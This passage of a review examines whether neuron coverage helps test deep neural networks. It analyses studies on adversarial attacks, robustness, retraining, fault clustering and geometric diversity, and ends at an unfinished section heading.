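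The *Inception Score* (IS) is high if InceptionV3 is confident about what each image shows and the images as a whole show many different things. With *p*(*c* | *x*) for the probability that InceptionV3 gives class *c* on image *x*, and *p*(*c*) for its average over all images,

IS = exp(average over *x* of KL(*p*(*c* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*c*)))

If the network were certain about every image and ten classes were equally common, the score would be 10.

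The *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID) compares two sets of images, here the altered images and the originals. It records the outputs of a late layer of InceptionV3 for each set and summarises them by their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the outputs vary together. The distance is

FID = ‖μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>2</sub>‖² + Tr(Σ<sub>1</sub> + Σ<sub>2</sub> − 2(Σ<sub>1</sub>Σ<sub>2</sub>)<sup>1/2</sup>)

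where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID means that the altered images are closer to the originals.

Harel-Canada's team left out the MNIST digits because attacks add noise to the blank background, which tends to make the images rate as more realistic on both scores. Four networks, two attacks, four thresholds and two scores again gave 64 correlations. Only one strongly linked higher coverage to more natural images, the IS for DenseNet121 under CW at *t* = 0.2. In 44 cases, higher coverage went with less natural images, and ten of these correlations were strong. On DAVE2 under PGD at *t* = 0.2, the correlation was −0.89 with IS and 0.97 with FID.

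This is the clearest harm in the study, but it doesn't always occur. The paper states that higher coverage invariably raises FID, but 8 of its 32 FID correlations are negative. Both scores are also imperfect measures of realism. A road scene may not match any ImageNet class, so a low IS is weak evidence of whether it looks real. FID measures distance from the original pictures, so even convincing rain would raise it. And 100 images is a small sample for estimating how the roughly two thousand outputs of that layer vary together.

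### Spread of predicted classes

The third outcome comes closest to the variety that supporters of neuron coverage hoped for. If a suite contains ten digits in equal numbers but the network calls every altered image an eight, the tests have exercised only one kind of answer. Harel-Canada's team called the opposite quality *output impartiality*, and measured it with Pielou's evenness, a score that ecologists use for the balance of species in a habitat. If *P<sub>k</sub>* is the share of images that the network assigns to class *k*, and |*C*| is the number of classes,

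evenness = −Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *P<sub>k</sub>* log *P<sub>k</sub>* / log |*C*|

The score is 1 if all classes are equally common among the answers and 0 if every answer is the same class. Answers split equally between two of ten classes score 0.30.

Three of the 64 correlations were strong and positive. However, in all three cases higher coverage also went with fewer successful attacks:

| Network, attack and threshold | Correlation with evenness | Correlation with attack success |
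|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, CW, *t* = 0 | 0.79 | −0.83 |
| FCNet10, CW, *t* = 0 | 0.77 | −0.67 |
| FCNet5, PGD, *t* = 0.2 | 0.74 | −0.52 |

This is probably because the suites start out balanced. If an attack fails on every image and the network answers correctly, the answers are perfectly even, and the suite gets the best possible score without exposing a single error. The spread of the wrong answers alone would have been a better measure of variety.

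The abstract claims that higher coverage leads to more biased predictions, but the correlations don't support this as a general rule. Of the 64 correlations, 39 are positive, and the average for each attack at each threshold is also positive.

A separate experiment gives a better reason to expect bias. For Conv2DNet, Harel-Canada's team took 100 images of each digit and ranked the digits by the neuron coverage they produced at ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. Eights had the highest coverage overall, with an average rank of 2.1, and sixes had the lowest, at 8.6. Making other digits look more like eights to the network would therefore be an easy way to raise coverage. The team then altered 300 images, 30 of each digit, with the added term. Coverage at *t* = 0.2 rose by about 40 percent, and 45 percent of the network's answers were now eights.

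The paper gives this suite an impartiality score of 0.26, which can't be right. A suite with 45 percent eights would score 0.30 even if all the other answers were a single digit. The thesis gives 0.7394 for what appears to be the same suite, so 0.26 is probably one minus the correct score. The answers are still skewed, but much less than a score of 0.26 would mean, and one suite from one digit network can't show how common such skew is.

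### Two goals in one search

Average attack success fell as Harel-Canada and colleagues increased λ, the weight on the added term. It was 65 percent without the term, 53 percent at λ = 1, 43 percent at λ = 1,000 and 35 percent at λ = 100,000. Activating more neurons may make errors harder to find, but the drop could also come from adding a second goal of any kind, since a search usually does worse at its first goal when it has to satisfy another. For example, requiring the attack to keep average brightness constant might also have lowered its success.

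The study could have separated these explanations with a control that added a term unrelated to coverage, at a comparable weight, to see whether attack success fell as far. It had no such control, so it shows how the added term affected these attacks but gives much less evidence about the effect of coverage.

The correlations for PGD also combine suites with different limits on how much each pixel can change: 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, on a scale where 1 is the difference between black and white. A looser limit makes attacks more successful and images less natural, and it may change coverage. The limit could therefore create a correlation or hide one, like suite size in the dispute over code coverage.

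Another problem is that the term, as written, pushes each image to activate a layer's neurons evenly, and images that have to activate everything at once seem likely to look strange. High coverage does not require this, since a hundred ordinary pictures that each activate a different group of neurons could also reach it. Harel-Canada's team regard this as a fault of coverage itself. In their example, a driving network has one neuron for vehicles and another for stop signs. A single picture with both would cover the two neurons, although the network might fail on a road with only one or neither. They are right that coverage permits this shortcut, but a different search could raise coverage without it.

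Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, used a term that avoids some of these problems. It rewards a neuron for spreading its outputs over its whole range across a batch of images, so no single image has to activate everything. They combined it with several attacks and also ran a search for coverage alone. These are the results for a CIFAR-10 network with no special training against attacks:

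| Alteration | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Random noise | 80% |
| Search for coverage alone | 81% |
| PGD | 13% |
| PGD with coverage term | 79% |
| CW | 14% |
| CW with coverage term | 57% |

The coverage term made PGD almost ineffective, but Piat and colleagues gave it a weight of 100, so competition between goals could also explain that result. Such competition can't explain why searching for coverage alone caused hardly any errors. On two other datasets, that search lowered accuracy by three percentage points for house numbers and two for clothing. Compared with the falling success rates, these results are better evidence that seeking coverage does little to find errors, at least with small changes to images and this definition of coverage.

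Harel-Canada and colleagues also repeated their analysis on suites from DeepXplore and DeepTest. DeepTest is the more useful comparison because its guided search does not target errors. Neither tool's suites showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and defects. But many of the driving scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering angles. Nobody can judge a network's driving from its mistakes on a blank image, so these suites are poor evidence for or against coverage.

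### How much the result rules out

The paper's abstract states that higher neuron coverage "leads to fewer defects detected". Its introduction instead describes the result as "a lack of correlation, not causation", in line with what Inozemtseva and Holmes had found for code coverage. It adds that neuron coverage is not useless, but that naively raising it could sacrifice other qualities. The thesis had gone further and concluded that neuron coverage is not a meaningful measure for testing networks. The introduction's description fits the data best, because the correlations with attack success changed sign between networks, attacks and thresholds.

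No one seems to have published a reply to the paper or reanalysed its suites. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicates a different study, on coverage and robustness. It cites the finding by Harel-Canada's team that their term weakens PGD, and criticises earlier work in general for using fairly small datasets and models and few kinds of attack.

Despite the missing control, the experiment rules out an assumption behind the early tools, that raising neuron coverage reliably yields a test suite that exposes more errors. If that were true, the correlation should have been clearly positive on most of the eight networks at some threshold, and it was not. The experiment does not show how coverage relates to mistakes on unaltered images, because every defect it counted came from an attack.

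## 2019 to 2026: coverage, robustness and retraining

When a test exposes a bug in an ordinary program, a programmer corrects the faulty lines. A neural network has no such lines, so developers usually add the inputs it got wrong to its training data, with the correct labels, and retrain it. Supporters of coverage expected that testing and retraining a network this way would make it more *robust*, meaning that small changes to an input would be less likely to change its answer. From 2019 on, several groups of researchers checked whether it did.

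### Two estimates of robustness

A network is robust at an input *x* up to a distance δ if it gives the same answer for every input within δ of *x*. Proving this takes too long for large networks, so Dong, Liu and colleagues used two estimates instead in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

The *Lipschitz constant* is an upper limit on how much a network's output can change for each unit of change in its input. In a layer where every neuron receives all the outputs of the layer before, it is the largest sum of absolute weights leading into any one neuron:

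α = max<sub>*k*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*w*<sub>*i*,*k*</sub>|

Here *w*<sub>*i*,*k*</sub> is the weight that neuron *k* gives to input *i*. A neuron with weights 0.8 and −0.5 has absolute weights that sum to 1.3, so if neither input changes by more than 0.1, its output changes by at most 0.13. In a simple chain of layers, the constants multiply, so two layers with constants of 1.3 and 2 give 2.6. A lower value means a more robust network.

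This limit describes a worst case that real inputs may never approach, and the product tends to grow with the number of layers. The limit also does not account for the gap between the highest class score and the next highest. Multiplying all the weights in the last layer by ten makes the constant ten times larger, although the same class still gets the highest score on every input.

The *CLEVER score* estimates a distance from a given image within which no change can alter the label. The method samples many points near the image and measures how steeply the winning class's lead over another class changes at each of them. It then uses the statistics of extreme values to estimate the steepest slope in the neighbourhood, and divides the lead at the original image by that slope. If "car" is 3 points ahead of "face" and the steepest slope is 10 points per unit of distance, no change smaller than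 0.3 should switch the label from "car" to "face". A higher score means a more robust network, but the score is an estimate and can miss a steep spot between the samples.

### A hundred networks and a fixed test set

Dong and colleagues trained 25 image classifiers, 14 on the MNIST digits and 11 on CIFAR-10. They generated adversarial examples for each one with three attack methods (FGSM, JSMA and CW) and retrained it separately with each set added to the training data, producing 75 more networks. They then used the original test images to measure eight coverage criteria, including neuron coverage and the DeepGauge criteria, on all 100 networks.

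Neuron coverage correlated negatively with the CLEVER score, with a Kendall's τ between −0.16 and −0.29, so the network with higher coverage was less robust in 58 to 65 percent of pairs, excluding ties. Neuron coverage did not correlate significantly with the Lipschitz constant. The only criterion with a positive correlation was SNAC, which counts neurons that exceed their training range. That correlation was weak and appeared only with CLEVER on CIFAR-10.

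These figures are weak evidence about testing, because Dong's team used the same test set on different networks, so every difference in coverage came from the networks. Inozemtseva and Holmes had compared different test suites on the same program. In the DeepXplore experiments, too, the same digits had covered a much larger share of the neurons in one network than in another, even though the first had not been tested more thoroughly.

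Such a difference can mean little. Suppose, for example, that a test suite activates five of a network's eight neurons, for a coverage of 62.5 percent. Adding two neurons that always output zero lowers coverage to 50 percent but changes neither the network's answers nor its robustness. Robustness also depends on how the network handles slightly altered versions of each image, which a test set of unaltered images does not include.

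The hundred networks are also not independent, since three quarters of them are retrained copies of the rest. They come from four families that differ greatly in size and depth, which could affect both coverage and robustness. Dong and colleagues noticed that some correlations changed sign between families, especially for the GoogLeNet networks, whose layers are unusually wide.

Their second analysis addressed retraining more directly. For each retrained network, they calculated how much its adversarial examples had added to the coverage of the test set, and compared this with the change in robustness. They found no correlation for any criterion except top-*k* neuron coverage, which correlated negatively with CLEVER on CIFAR-10. So examples that added more coverage were not better for retraining. But all the examples came from attacks that ignore coverage, and the result might differ for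 inputs generated to raise it.

Dong and colleagues suggest that retraining may be an unreliable way to repair a network. Correcting a line of code leaves the rest of the program unchanged, while retraining adjusts all the weights and can produce a rather different network.

*NCCR* (2025) judges robustness by how much neuron coverage changes when the input is altered, rather than by a fixed coverage value. It also calls blindly raising coverage unreasonable, because the neurons that an image activates depend largely on its class. Pei and colleagues saw the same pattern in pairs of digits in 2017, but took it as support for neuron coverage.

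### Coverage-guided tests against a gradient attack

*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared a coverage-guided tool with an attack that ignores coverage, using eight networks for digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers. Harel-Canada and colleagues instead added a coverage goal to existing attacks.

Yan and colleagues first checked whether robustness rises along with the coverage of the training data. They generated a large pool of adversarial examples, added the 250 that raised coverage most to the training data, retrained the network and repeated this ten times. Coverage rose, but the robustness measures went up and down, and most of the correlations between coverage and robustness were weak. Coverage had little room to rise, because the digit training set already activated every neuron at thresholds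 of 0.1 and 0.3. They did not add the same number of randomly chosen examples for comparison.

Yan and colleagues next generated 1,000 images for each network with DeepHunter, the coverage-guided fuzzer, and 1,000 with the PGD attack. PGD images fooled the networks 88.7 to 100 percent of the time, and DeepHunter images 61.7 to 94.4 percent. DeepHunter had the higher rate on only one network, VGG-16. It also changed the images more: its largest pixel change averaged 3 to 100 times that of PGD. Yan and colleagues concede that this measure is unfair to a tool that shifts and rotates pictures. Moving a white stroke slightly to the left turns some black pixels white without changing the digit.

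PGD's lead is unsurprising, since it searches directly for errors. A more informative result came from Yan's team, who modified the attack to limit the change in coverage during the search. It still succeeded almost every time. Errors were therefore plentiful without any new coverage, as Li and colleagues had argued in 2019.

Finally, Yan and colleagues retrained each network in two ways, once on coverage-guided images and once on PGD examples. The table gives the change in accuracy on DeepHunter images, in percentage points, and the accuracy under PGD attack:

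| Network | DeepHunter images, after coverage-guided retraining | DeepHunter images, after PGD training | PGD attack, after coverage-guided retraining | PGD attack, after PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (digits) | +2.4 | +3.4 | 0% | 19.2% |
| LeNet-4 (digits) | +2.3 | +1.1 | 0% | 9.6% |
| LeNet-5 (digits) | +1.1 | +0.2 | 0% | 30.5% |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | −47.4 | −1.4 | 10.0% | 40.9% |
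| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | +1.4 | −1.7 | 0.1% | 36.6% |
| SADL-1 (house numbers) | +6.9 | −4.8 | 0% | 46.6% |
| SADL-2 (house numbers) | +5.9 | −4.8 | 0.1% | 44.6% |
| SADL-3 (house numbers) | +5.1 | −5.2 | 1.1% | 50.6% |

They concluded that each kind of retraining helps only against its own kind of input. Coverage-guided retraining gave no protection against PGD. (The 10 percent for VGG-16 is no better than guessing among ten classes, because retraining failed and the network could no longer recognise ordinary photographs either.) PGD training did not help the photograph and house-number networks on DeepHunter images. Contrary to this conclusion, however, it improved all three digit networks on those images, and LeNet-1 gained more from it than from coverage-guided retraining.

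The gains from coverage-guided retraining were small, and ResNet-20 gained 1.4 points but lost 16.4 points on ordinary photographs. The figures also don't fit the earlier experiment, in which LeNet-1 misclassified 92.5 percent of DeepHunter's images. Here, LeNet-1 classified about 88 percent of the DeepHunter images correctly before retraining. The second set presumably included altered images that the network had never misclassified. If so, retraining removed about a fifth of LeNet-1's mistakes, a larger improvement than the 2.4-point gain suggests.

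### Errors that adversarial training leaves behind

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated this work. It confirmed that gradient-based methods are better than coverage-driven ones at finding errors and making networks more robust, and that retraining on gradient attacks does not repair the errors that coverage-driven tools find.

The simplest explanation for the second result was that the two methods change images differently. PGD adjusts pixels by following a gradient, while DeepHunter also rotates, shifts and stretches the image. The replication therefore limited the coverage-driven search to changes that a gradient can follow. Adversarial training still failed to repair the errors this search found, so rotation and similar changes cannot fully explain the result.

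Coverage-driven tools may be useful for finding failures that PGD misses, even if they find fewer errors in total. PGD training prepares a network for the worst change within a narrow limit on each pixel. A darker picture can lie far outside that limit, because darkening changes every pixel by a large amount in the same direction. Developers who tested only with PGD could believe that a driving network was safe when it still failed at dusk.

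But the benefit may come from altering the images, which doesn't require measuring coverage. To test this, researchers could retrain one copy of a network on altered images that raised coverage and another copy on an equal number that did not. If coverage identifies especially valuable tests, the first copy should become more robust than the second.

### Retraining a person detector with and without coverage

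Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, made a similar comparison on a more practical task. They trained a network, YOLOv3, on 10,000 pictures of crowds to draw boxes around the people, and set aside another 5,000 for finding bugs. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which is high if the network finds most of the people and draws few false boxes.

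They altered pictures either with natural changes, such as different brightness, sharpness or cropping, or with Daedalus, an attack that makes a detector report large numbers of people who are not there. An altered picture counted as a bug if the network's score on it was at most 60 percent of its score on the original, or at most 30 percent in a stricter version. In some runs, the altered picture also had to have higher coverage than the original, measured by neuron coverage, SNAC, NBC (which also counts neurons that fall below their training range) or SNAC and NBC combined.

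Pavlitskaya and colleagues then retrained the detector on the bugs from each run, which gave 16 networks with the coverage condition and 4 without it. The table shows the average improvement in mAP relative to the original detector, worked out from the results for each network:

| Bugs used for retraining | Pictures used for scoring | Without coverage condition | With coverage condition |
|---|---|---|---|
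| Natural changes | Unaltered | +25.9% | +26.3% |
| Natural changes | Corrupted (noise, blur, snow and so on) | +39.3% | +36.7% |
| Natural changes | Adversarial | +63.5% | +60.2% |
| Daedalus attack | Unaltered | +27.2% | +26.3% |
| Daedalus attack | Corrupted (noise, blur, snow and so on) | +36.0% | +35.9% |
| Daedalus attack | Adversarial | +67.2% | +63.5% |

Five of the six averages are higher without the coverage condition, but the differences are small. The two networks retrained on natural bugs without the condition differed by ten percentage points on adversarial pictures, so chance could easily account for a gap of three or four points. Among the ten networks retrained on natural bugs, the two that used plain neuron coverage improved least on both adversarial and corrupted pictures. Two networks are too few to show that neuron coverage does harm, but there is no sign in these results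 that it helps.

The condition was also an unusual form of guidance because it compared each altered picture only with its own original, so a picture could qualify without activating any neuron that earlier pictures had missed. The condition could only exclude bugs, so it probably left fewer pictures for retraining, which might explain the slightly lower averages.

Retraining itself seems to have been very effective, raising mAP on adversarial pictures by 60 percent, from 28.7 to about 46. However, the detector also improved by about 26 percent on unaltered pictures, which suggests that it benefited from more data in general. The bugs came from pictures the original detector had not trained on, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues added these pictures to the training data along with the altered versions. Retraining a detector on a random selection of the same 5,000 pictures would have shown how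 much the search for bugs contributed.

All of the retrained detectors were more robust than the original on average. Most had lower neuron coverage than the original but some had higher, which is another reason not to treat coverage as a sign of a robust network.

### Seven criteria, similar gains

Gains from retraining also appear in a larger recent study, *FuzzInsight*. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) ran a fuzzer based on DeepHunter on images of digits, house numbers and traffic signs, and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They combined seven coverage criteria with three ways of choosing the next image to alter, giving 84 set-ups across the four datasets. The fuzzer applied changes such as fog, rain and blur, and they retrained the networks on the images that caused errors.

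Accuracy on fuzzed images held back from retraining rose by 77.5 percentage points on average, while accuracy on the original test images fell by only 0.37 points. Part of this gain comes from the experiment's design. The fuzzer started from images that the network classified correctly and saved an altered version only if the network misclassified it. If all the held-back images were of this kind, accuracy on them started at zero. They also came from the same fuzzer as the retraining images and had the same kinds of change, so the gain does not show how well the network would classify images altered in other ways. Yan's results suggest that retraining might not make it robust to PGD at all.

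The seven criteria led to similar improvements, but their running times differed widely. A run guided by latent space class dispersion, which is based on how widely the network's internal representations of a class spread, took 128 minutes on average. Neuron coverage took 8.7 times as long, and *k*-multisection coverage took more than two days. Vekariya and colleagues sensibly recommend the faster criteria. But if criteria that measure different things lead to similar improvements, the choice of criterion may not matter much, and an unguided search could work as well and be faster still. The study did not test this, because all 84 set-ups used some form of coverage.

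### Training a network for high coverage

A more direct approach is to reward coverage during training itself, so that fewer neurons remain unexercised. Piat and colleagues tried this in the preprint of July 2023 that also added coverage to attacks. They subtracted the coverage term from those attacks from the error that training minimises. On CIFAR-10, the networks had the following accuracies:

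| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD | CW | Search for coverage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82% | 20% | 13% | 14% | 81% |
| With coverage term | 81% | 40% | 28% | 14% | 58% |
| On PGD examples | 79% | 69% | 71% | 74% | 82% |
| On examples from PGD with coverage term | 77% | 34% | 34% | 41% | 84% |

Piat and colleagues report no clear correlation between coverage and robustness in their abstract, but coverage training doubled accuracy under the FGSM and PGD attacks. Accuracy under PGD also roughly doubled on pictures of house numbers, from 24 to 47 percent, and rose from 7 to 18 percent on pictures of clothing. They conclude that coverage is a *regulariser*, an extra term that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, and that training with it is better than ordinary training.

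That conclusion is too generous, because the benefit depends on the attack. Against CW, coverage training made no difference on CIFAR-10 or clothing and added only eight percentage points on house numbers. An attacker can choose whichever method works best, so a defence that CW defeats provides little security. The paper's results also contradict its claim of a slight improvement on every measure of adversarial robustness. A search for coverage alone hardly affected the ordinary CIFAR-10 network but caused the coverage-trained one to misclassify 42 percent of the images.

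Training on PGD examples protected the network much better against all three attacks. Adding the coverage term to those examples cut accuracy under PGD from 71 to 34 percent, probably because the term weakens the attack and so makes the training examples easier.

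## 2020 to 2026: does a test set's coverage predict how many faults it reveals?

To check coverage more directly than by retraining a network, researchers can build many test sets of the same size for it, measure the coverage of each, and see whether those with higher coverage reveal more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes did this for Java programs in 2014. The first large experiments of this kind on neural networks date from 2020, and their results depend heavily on what the researchers counted as a fault and where the errors came from.

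### Test sets with more and fewer errors

In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Junjie Chen and colleagues (2020) compared seven coverage criteria on nine pairs of datasets and networks. A later, extended version, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*, compared eight criteria on ten pairs. Six of its networks classify images, two choose steering angles, one recognises spoken words and one sorts newsgroup posts by topic.

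The longer version starts with a comparison missing from *DeepGauge*. A set of 5,000 MNIST digits gave LeNet-5 a *k*-multisection coverage (KMNC) of 61.5 percent. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 65.9 percent, but adding 5,000 ordinary digits instead raised it to 68.8 percent. The larger number of tests could therefore explain the whole rise in KMNC that Ma and colleagues linked to defects.

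For the main experiment, the Tianjin team built 500 test sets of 800 inputs for each network. For each set, they randomly chose what share of the inputs the network would get wrong, from 0 to 70 percent. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation between coverage and this share. In a second experiment, they held the share of errors at 50 percent and varied how many classes the images came from. In a third, they varied the share of errors again but took all the images from one tenth of the classes.

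The table gives the lowest and highest correlations across the six image classifiers and four attack methods. Importance-driven coverage, the newest of the eight criteria, counts combinations of activity levels only among the neurons that contribute most to the network's decisions.

| Criterion | With share of errors, all classes | With number of classes | With share of errors, a tenth of the classes |
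|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, *t* = 0.5 | −0.64 to 0.40 | 0.65 to 1.00 | 0.38 to 0.96 |
| KMNC, *k* = 1,000 | −0.98 to 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.99 | −0.85 to 0.99 |
| SNAC | −0.37 to 0.79 | −0.95 to 0.83 | −0.69 to 0.86 |
| TKNC, *k* = 10 | −0.50 to 0.44 | 0.72 to 1.00 | 0.01 to 0.99 |
| Importance-driven coverage | −0.78 to 0.45 | 0.05 to 0.99 | −0.48 to 0.96 |
| Surprise coverage, LSA | 0.18 to 0.98 | −0.83 to 0.25 | −0.04 to 0.99 |
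| Surprise coverage, DSA | −0.60 to 0.98 | −0.78 to 0.92 | −0.85 to 0.99 |

When all classes were present, neuron coverage did not help identify the sets with more errors. KMNC was usually lower for those sets. The team found that inputs causing errors pushed neurons towards the ends of their training ranges, so a set with many errors repeatedly covered the same few sections. SNAC did well mainly with FGSM, an attack that changes images more than the other three and so drives more neurons outside their training ranges.

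Surprise coverage did much better, although the DSA version had a negative correlation on CIFAR-100 under all four attacks. Most of the misclassified inputs in this experiment were adversarial examples, while all the correctly classified inputs were ordinary images. LeNet-5 misclassified only 128 of the 10,000 ordinary MNIST test images, and a set with 70 percent errors needs 560. The experiment therefore mostly measured how well each criterion distinguishes adversarial examples from ordinary images, and Kim and colleagues had already shown that surprise is good at this.

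The result also depends on the upper bound for surprise. The team set it to the highest value of any test input, so even the most surprising images counted. When they gradually lowered the bound for one network, excluding the most surprising 2 to 10 percent of inputs, the correlation fell each time. Setting the bound to exclude irrelevant images, as Kim and colleagues intended, may therefore make the criterion worse at predicting errors.

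### Coverage and the number of classes

Neuron coverage rose reliably with the number of classes, as Pei and colleagues' comparison of digit pairs would suggest. (The correlations look stronger than they would for individual test sets, because the team used only the median coverage at each of ten levels.)

In the third experiment, neuron coverage also correlated with errors. If a set contains only 7s and the network mistakes one of them for a 1, that image probably activates neurons that the other 7s do not. In a set with all ten digits, actual 1s have already activated those neurons, so the error adds no coverage. The Tianjin team therefore recommends neuron coverage for generating tests from a few classes at a time, and describes its conclusions as more positive than those of earlier studies.

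The explanation is convincing, but it makes neuron coverage largely unnecessary here. In a dataset with ten classes, a tenth of the classes is a single class. If a tester knows that every image shows a seven, any other answer is an error, whatever the neurons do. The team also ran a search guided by neuron coverage, starting from 200 digits, and it produced more errors when the digits came from fewer classes. They report no unguided search for comparison.

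The correlations were stronger for the steering networks, but inconsistent. For one network, the correlation between neuron coverage and errors was 0.65 when pictures were altered with small patches and −0.76 when they were made lighter or darker. A tester would have to know what kind of error to expect before deciding whether high coverage was a good sign.

### Grouping errors into faults

The Tianjin team counted every misclassified input separately, even if many were versions of one mistake. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, tried to count distinct faults instead, using only natural images. Their method has five steps:

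1. Run the network on the training and test images and collect the ones it gets wrong.
2. Pass each of these through VGG-16, a separate network trained on ImageNet, and record 512 outputs that describe the picture's content. Add the correct class and the network's wrong answer.
3. Compress this list to fewer numbers while keeping similar images close together.
4. Use a clustering program to find dense groups of images, and discard isolated images as noise.
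5. Treat each group as one fault. A test set detects the fault if it contains at least one image from the group.

This reduced 9,270 errors to 85 clusters for LeNet-5 on MNIST, and 3,575 errors to 177 clusters for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. For each network, the researchers tried more than 500 combinations of compression and clustering settings and chose the one that gave the most compact and well-separated clusters. Errors in the same cluster still don't necessarily have a common cause.

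To check for common causes, Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained two CIFAR-10 networks on 85 percent of the images in one cluster, together with the original training data. They then tested the network on the remaining 15 percent. They did this for each of the ten largest clusters:

| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the same cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0% | 0% |
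| 12-layer network, retrained | 66.6% | 27.7% |
| ResNet-20, retrained | 69.0% | 29.8% |

The original accuracies are zero because the clusters contain only errors. The gap between the two columns shows that correcting some errors in a cluster helps more with the rest of that cluster than with errors outside it, so the errors in a cluster are related.

The result is weaker evidence that the failures in a cluster share a cause. The clustering used each image's correct class and the network's wrong answer, so one cluster might consist mostly of cats classified as dogs. Training on more of those cats would make the network more likely to output "cat", which would correct many of the others even if each had been misclassified for a different reason. To rule this out, the researchers could have retrained the network on cats mistaken for dogs from other clusters. The improvement on other clusters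 is also hard to interpret, because retraining on the original data alone might have changed the network's answer on some borderline images.

Creating the causes deliberately allows a firmer test. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) describes experiments with planted failure scenarios, which let the researchers check whether a cluster contained images from only one scenario and whether every scenario had a cluster. But they left out clusters without planted failures, assuming these had other causes. So even this method can't confirm that the clusters found in an ordinary network correspond to separate faults.

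*Detecting Faults vs. Revealing Failures* points out that in ordinary software too, a fault is only a hypothesis about the cause of a failure, and several faults may explain the same failure. A programmer can test the hypothesis by changing the suspected line, but a cluster gives the developer only a set of similar pictures. "Groups of similar errors" would be a more accurate name for the clusters than "faults", though the number of clusters is still a better measure of variety than the raw number of errors.

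### Coverage compared with geometric diversity

With this measure of faults, Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared seven coverage criteria with two measures of how much the images in a set differ. Neither diversity measure uses the network under test. *Geometric diversity* treats the VGG-16 features of each image as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and is high when the arrows point in different directions. If the rows of the matrix *V* contain the features of the images in a set *S*,

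*G*(*S*) = det(*V* · *V*<sup>T</sup>)

*V*<sup>T</sup> is *V* with its rows and columns exchanged, and det is the determinant. *G* is the square of the volume that the arrows span. With only two features, images with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a square of area 1, so *G* = 1. Images with the features (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are more alike and span an area of 0.6, so *G* = 0.36. For two identical images, *G* = 0. The second measure combines the standard deviations of all the features.

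The researchers drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, for six pairs of networks and datasets. This made 30 settings. In each, they calculated Spearman's correlation between every measure and the number of error clusters in the set:

| Measure | Settings with a statistically significant positive correlation, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of features | 10 |
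| KMNC | 5 |
| TKNC | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, LSA | 3 |
| Neuron coverage, *t* = 0.1 | 2 |
| NBC | 2 |
| SNAC | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, DSA | 0 |

They concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection and that testers should consider geometric diversity instead.

Counting significant results exaggerates the contrast between geometric diversity and neuron coverage, because with only 60 test sets a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant. On the two MNIST networks, the clothing network and the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, geometric diversity had an average correlation of 0.31 and neuron coverage 0.09. By a rough calculation, the more diverse of two test sets would have more error clusters about 60 percent of the time, and the one with higher neuron coverage about 53 percent of the time. Neuron coverage had a positive correlation in 16 of these 20 settings, so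 there may be a real relationship, but one too weak to establish with 60 test sets or to be of much practical use.

Geometric diversity also calls for caution because both it and the error clusters are computed from VGG-16 features. A set whose images are spread widely across those features seems likely to include images from more clusters, whatever the network's real faults are. The researchers looked for a related problem by clustering all the test images, including those the network classified correctly. Sets with images from more of these general clusters did not have images from more error clusters. This is reassuring, but forming the error clusters with features from a different network would be a better check.

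The correlations for geometric diversity are also surprisingly uniform. If each setting used its own 60 random sets, chance alone should give the correlations a standard deviation of about 0.12. Across the same 20 settings, the standard deviation is 0.14 for neuron coverage but less than 0.04 for geometric diversity. The paper does not discuss this, and an independent replication would be worthwhile.

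In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan's team found no significant correlation between the misclassification rate and the same kinds of diversity and coverage measures. They took this as a sign that repeated errors hide the real relationship. It also means that the advantage of diversity depends on how they define a fault. The negative result for neuron coverage doesn't depend on that definition, because coverage predicted neither the misclassification rate nor the number of clusters.

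The low accuracy of this study's LeNet-5 limits the results for all the measures. The network classified only 87.9 percent of MNIST test images correctly, compared with 98.7 percent for the Tianjin team's. It therefore made nearly ten times as many errors, many of them probably on easy digits that a properly trained network would recognise.

### Why the two studies disagree

A difference in sampling may explain why the two studies seem to disagree on diversity. The Tianjin team found that neuron coverage rises with the number of classes in a test set. Aghababaeyan's team found a significant positive correlation between coverage and geometric diversity in only 13 of 175 settings, but the number of classes hardly varied in their study, because a random sample of 100 images from ten equally common classes almost always includes all ten. Neuron coverage may distinguish a set of sevens from a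 set of all ten digits, but not one random sample from another.

The studies' results also conflict on surprise coverage. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* reports that surprise coverage correlates with error detection and that criteria based on neuron outputs do not. That matches the Tianjin results, in which most of the errors were adversarial examples. But on natural images grouped into clusters, the DSA version of surprise coverage was the only measure with no significant positive correlation. The type of error probably explains much of the difference, since an attack moves an image away from the training data in a way that a badly written digit may not. Different definitions of a fault could also have contributed.

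### Choosing which images to label

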